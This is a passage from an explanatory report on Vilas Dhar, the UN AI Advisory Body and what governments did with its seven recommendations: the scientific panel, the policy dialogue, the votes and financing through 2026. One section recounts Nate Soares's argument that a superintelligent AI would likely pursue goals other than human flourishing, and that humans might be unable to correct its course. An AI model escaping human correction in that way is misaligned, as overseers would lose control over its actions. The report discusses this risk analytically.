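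Dhar has also hinted at disagreements without describing them. At the Carnegie Council, the academic Francesco Lapenta asked the panel what had been lost in the negotiations. Chola Milambo, the Zambian ambassador who had helped lead the talks on the Global Digital Compact, named a dashboard for tracking countries' progress. Dhar asked to step outside his "UN hat" and said that he was proud of the Advisory Body's report, but that people should ask what had been left out and why, and that civil society could take up ideas from the "cutting-room floor". He said some of his own favourite ideas had not ended up in the form that people might expect.

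He named none of them, and admitted that he was still "moderating" himself. Lapenta had asked mainly about drafts of the Compact, but Dhar's answer covered both documents, so it is unclear which of his ideas had changed, or in which document. His answer does show that he didn't get everything he wanted. He later told Imminent that the work was a search for principles broad enough for 193 countries to accept, which would have made it hard to include one member's more demanding proposals.

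### The risk of extinction

In the Chronicle interview, Dhar criticised people who emphasise the risk that AI could destroy humanity. He described "the existential risk crowd" as often very self-interested, associated them with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and complained that they had taken over the public conversation. The published interview contains no evidence for the charge of self-interest, and people with funding can still be right. Dhar's own foundation also had money and views to promote. His concern about attention is more substantial, because time lawmakers spend on extinction leaves less for harms that AI is already causing.

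Dhar was more conciliatory on WNYC in 2025, where the host, Brian Lehrer, introduced him as a current member of the Advisory Body although its term had ended. Lehrer played a clip of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued that a future in which humans are happy, healthy and free is a narrow target that humans themselves often miss, though many are trying to hit it. He said that nobody knows how to make AI systems aim at it, so a system smarter than any human would probably head somewhere else. Lehrer added that humans might then be unable to correct its course.

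Dhar replied that Soares's warning described a real potential threat that deserved study. He thought much of its emotional force came from a more familiar feeling, that nobody had asked ordinary people what the internet or social media should become. He accepted that AI could get out of control if people made the wrong choices about governing it, but he offered a second possibility: "if we govern it, we thrive." As evidence he pointed to wildfire forecasting and to AI tools that communities had helped to build, for example in front-line health care.

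Dhar did not address Soares's central premise, that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals. Governance could still be part of an answer if, for instance, governments forbade anyone to build a superintelligent system until its makers could show that they controlled it. Dhar did not propose this. The red lines he suggested were that AI should never have autonomous control of lethal weapons and should not make decisions about people's welfare without human involvement. Those rules govern how people use AI and would offer little protection from a system its users could not control. The health and wildfire tools show that existing AI can be useful, which Soares could accept without changing his view of superintelligence.

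One listener also asked Dhar how UN guidelines could bind companies that break rules until someone catches them. Dhar answered that governments and civil society should build their own AI capacity, so that a few firms no longer controlled the technology, and that regulation should have positive aims as well as limits. These measures might weaken the companies' hold over time, but they would not make a company comply with a rule today.

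The clip of Soares, about 45 seconds long, was also incomplete. It included no estimate of when anyone might build a superintelligent system and no argument that the problem of control cannot be solved. Dhar's point that people are already making important choices about AI holds whether or not Soares is right.

In July 2025 Dhar made a point close to Soares's premise, telling POLITICO in *5 Questions for Vilas Dhar* that people were giving AI agents autonomy without really knowing how to control what they would do or become. But in the same interview he welcomed how quickly public discussion had moved from existential risk, security and regulation to practical uses. He did not explain why he welcomed less attention to control if the problem remained unsolved.

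Members of the Advisory Body held quite different views on this. One member, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, funds work on existential risk and helped found a Cambridge research centre on the subject. At the Summit of the Future panel, UN human rights chief Volker Türk named loss of control as the biggest challenge for AI governance, according to GZERO Media. The interim report mentioned the possibility of uncontrollable AI threatening humanity's existence and noted disagreement about how to assess it. The final report said that the members did not know whether a utopian or dystopian future was more likely and had concentrated on the near term, though it kept loss of control as a possible reason to create an agency later. The near-term focus fits Dhar's priorities, but the reports did not repeat his criticism of people who worry about extinction.

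## What governments did with the recommendations

By late 2026, UN member states had carried out two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations by creating the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. Other UN bodies had taken on parts of three more. The network of training centres was at an early stage, and the global fund had a target of $3 billion but no publicly known contributions.

| Recommendation | Result | What existed by late 2026 |
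|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Adopted with a narrower mandate | 40 experts who owe one report a year |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Adopted but less frequent | A meeting of up to two days, once a year |
| 3. Standards exchange | Partly adopted | A database of AI standards |
| 4. Capacity network | Begun | A network that states have agreed to form, according to Guterres |
| 5. Global fund | Not yet adopted | A financing plan and a target |
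| 6. Data framework | Replaced | A UN working group on data governance |
| 7. AI office | Changed | A UN digital office with a wider remit |

### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. In it, they agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, but not a global fund. They asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways to finance AI capacity, taking into account the fund the Advisory Body had proposed. They assigned data governance to a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, although the Advisory Body had suggested the UN's trade law commission.

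Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the panel and dialogue would work. The talks resulted in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

The Scientific Panel is the size the Advisory Body had in mind, but it has less to do. The Assembly asked for one summary report a year, with thematic briefs if the panel thinks them necessary, and dropped the quarterly digests and extra reports that the Advisory Body had wanted. The panel's co-chairs can also update the Assembly up to twice a year, so they could raise a new danger between reports. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means the panel can describe a problem and the options but should not tell governments what to do.

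The Global Dialogue meets once a year, rather than twice as the Advisory Body recommended. Its agenda includes human rights, computing capacity in developing countries, and open-source software, data and models. The last two are close to Dhar's interests, though Guterres had promoted open data and models since 2020. The resolution leaves out the Advisory Body's proposal that states use the dialogue to share information about serious AI incidents.

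The Assembly also confined both bodies to non-military AI, so Dhar's red line against AI with autonomous control of lethal weapons is a matter for other forums. The Advisory Body had suggested that the UN's disarmament office could contribute to the dialogue on military systems.

Neither body got its own budget. The Assembly told Guterres to support them "within existing resources" and invited voluntary donations, which the UN must disclose. Much of the work the Advisory Body had planned for a new AI office went to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The standards database came out of a summit held by the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the research institute IISD. It could serve as the register the Advisory Body wanted, but a database alone doesn't give people a way to debate the quality of standards or decide where new ones are needed.

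### The votes and Dhar's figure of 193 countries

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but still wanted robust help with AI capacity.

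Dhar wrote in *The U.N.'s AI Turning Point*, a September 2025 TIME essay, that 193 countries had "chosen to act together". This is a defensible description of the August decision, since any member state could have asked for a vote on the AI resolution and none did. The United States requested a vote at the same meeting on a different resolution, which it alone opposed, but let the AI resolution through. However, consensus only shows that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote. Dhar's opening sentence was more careful, referring to "nearly every nation on Earth".

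The consensus broke on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the result was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) gives the reasons of two of the four countries that did not vote in favour:

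- The United States called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. It wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition.
- Ukraine abstained, although it supported the panel, because it believed that the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

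Paraguay also voted against and Tunisia abstained. Newsday reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The count does not include the other 72 member states. About three-fifths of the UN's members therefore backed the panel's membership, and the main opponent was the United States, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are based. That could be a serious handicap for a panel that depends on companies for much of its information.

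Dhar also called the resolution the first time nations had tried to govern AI together, which is an overstatement. The Advisory Body's final report cites a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024.

### The panel's members and first report

In his essay, Dhar set two tests for the new institutions: who would sit on the panel and how the world would finance AI. He thought the panel would lose legitimacy if a few governments and powerful firms dominated it, and he hoped for experts "from Nairobi to New Delhi to New York".

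The panel does well on nationality. Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists members from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The G7 countries hold nine seats and African countries eight. This is a real change for African countries, most of which had been party to none of the seven AI initiatives that the Advisory Body examined. Dhar is not on the panel, but its members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Bilal Mateen, who had doubted that AI needed its own fund.

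The influence of companies is harder to judge. Minkara (2026) reports that some members come from the private sector, but UN India's list gives members' countries, not their employers. Resolution 79/325 allows no more than two members to share an affiliation and requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but it does not require the UN to publish those disclosures. At the February meeting, the United Kingdom asked the panel to agree on how it would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to make those procedures public.

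The members had less than five months to prepare for the first Global Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. There they presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports that they also concluded that governing AI would take stronger public institutions and sustained investment in scientific capacity, especially in developing countries. That conclusion is consistent with Dhar's views, but many people with no connection to him share it.

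The Manushya Foundation (2026), a Southeast Asian human rights organisation, harshly criticised the panel in a statement on 10 July. It argued that the panel had gathered damning evidence of how much capital a few companies had accumulated, then retreated into "technocratic, market-friendly remedies" such as training programmes, literacy campaigns and impact assessments. It wanted the panel to make the ownership and business model of the big technology companies its central finding, and the UN to stop treating those companies as partners.

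Part of this complaint is really about the mandate. The panel was not allowed to prescribe policy, so it could hardly demand that governments break up or constrain particular companies. But it could have named the companies and measured their share of computing power, data or revenue, which are matters of fact. The criticism also applies to some of Dhar's own positions. He shares the worry about concentrated power, but he usually proposes building public alternatives alongside the companies, and the foundation works with Google's charitable arm.

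### Money for AI capacity

Guterres responded to the Compact's request for financing options in a July 2025 United Nations report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. He kept the Advisory Body's aim of putting a floor under the AI divide. He also sorted countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that build large models.

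The money would go mainly to the bottom two tiers, where private investors expect too little return. It would give each country enough skills, computing power, data and ready-made models to start testing its own uses of AI, along with a national strategy. In 2024, 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy. Over the two to four years that Guterres had in mind, the fund would spend between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, a range that includes the Advisory Body's own estimate.

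Governments and foundations would provide the core of the money. Guterres also suggested less familiar sources:

- Technology platforms could donate a tiny share of the value of their transactions, for example 0.01% to 0.05%.
- Donor countries could pledge money for 10 or 20 years ahead. Investors would buy bonds backed by those pledges, so that the fund could spend the money at once, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does.
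- Creditor countries could cancel a poorer country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI capacity.

All of these depend on goodwill, and a platform can stop donating at any time. Even at the 0.05% rate, platforms would have to commit $2 trillion in transactions to raise $1 billion. Guterres pointed to Unitaid, a health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion from a charge on airline tickets, but that took almost twenty years.

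The plan has much in common with the public-interest framing. Guterres called public investment "essential" and wanted foundations that already fund AI capacity in neglected regions to help set up a platform where funders would coordinate their grants. The McGovern Foundation would be one such foundation. He also partly accommodated Mateen's objection. He still wanted a new fund, but one that borrowed methods from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, such as paying countries as they meet agreed targets.

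The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks this part of the Compact as "Completed". The milestone only required Guterres to submit his report, so it could be met without anyone contributing money.

In December 2025, at the UN's 20-year review of its World Summit on the Information Society, the Group of 77 wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity and technology transfer. The EU and others preferred to keep the Compact's approach, and the outcome mostly reaffirmed existing processes, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). Governments did invite the UN's telecommunications agency to set up a task force on gaps in digital financing generally.

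Guterres tried again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He set the fund's target at $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, UN Geneva (2026) reported. The target was about 350 times what donors had paid into the Digital Cooperation Fund, which supported the Advisory Body. By late 2026 there was no public sign that any government, company or foundation had pledged or paid money to the new fund, though some may have made private offers.

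The capacity network has got further. In New Delhi, Guterres said he was pleased that member states had responded to his call for a "Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation" on AI capacity in the developing world, according to the South Asian Herald (2026). States can join by offering their own centres, which is easier than paying into a common fund. The McGovern Foundation paid for blueprints for centres in 2025, after Dhar's term had ended. If the network uses them, they would be the foundation's most direct contribution to any of the seven recommendations.

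### Dhar's test on financing, and Current AI

In the TIME essay, Dhar argued that venture capital and private markets largely set the incentives for AI, and that financing had to become "part of the governance infrastructure". He was encouraged that the UN's digital office was exploring voluntary financing. The foundation's reprint of the essay doesn't mention the foundation's grant to that office or Dhar's time on the body that had proposed the fund.

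The UN has not passed this test so far. Public money for AI exists elsewhere. The EU launched a €200 billion investment drive in early 2025, and an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. But in his July 2025 report, Guterres warned that several such announcements lacked an identified source of funding. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might still get nothing.

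Dhar also had hopes for Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI that began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its backers, who included the French government, foundations and technology companies, announced an initial $400 million. Dhar did not tell WNYC how much the McGovern Foundation would contribute. He hoped Current AI would raise $2.5 billion, nearly as much as the UN fund's target. Current AI can seek that money without the agreement of 193 governments, but countries that need the money have no guaranteed say in how the initiative spends it.

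In a 2025 interview with Context, *Call for 'moral courage' as AI expert charts road ahead*, Dhar still described the UN as a promising place to bring together governments that can invest in public AI, companies that know the technology and civil society groups that know what communities need. As an example of such investment, he cited the Chilean government's work with regional partners on an open-source language model that anyone can use.

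By February 2026, Dhar was emphasising the need for countries to build their own systems. Speaking to Jeelani before the New Delhi summit, he said that companies innovate and governments regulate, but that someone also had to build a "new layer" of organisations, tools, data and computing power for public purposes. He thought India could do this with a "public AI stack" because it had large data sets and experience with public digital systems, though it lacked advanced chips and had lost many AI specialists to private companies. He wanted the stack to be based on public investment and ownership. He said philanthropy should think 30 years ahead, and that it had invested in expertise and public awareness "instead of leading with financing". The published excerpts of the conversation do not mention the UN fund. On the Brookings podcast in November 2026, Dhar and Nicol Turner Lee discussed how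 to pay for "AI for all".

### November 2026

Later that month, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This was more than the Advisory Body was ready to recommend in 2024. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which the Assembly had left out of the Global Dialogue's mandate.

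Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. The Advisory Body had wanted its network and fund to do much the same thing. People were still proposing it two years later, which suggests that neither the network nor the fund was yet doing it on a significant scale.

On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. The EU thought the text tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural complaints. These countries were voting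 on Russia's text, so the result does not show that they had turned against the panel or the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue.

That meeting is due in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly can decide during the review whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Guterres appointed the Advisory Body and has been the fund's main advocate. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to raise the $3 billion.
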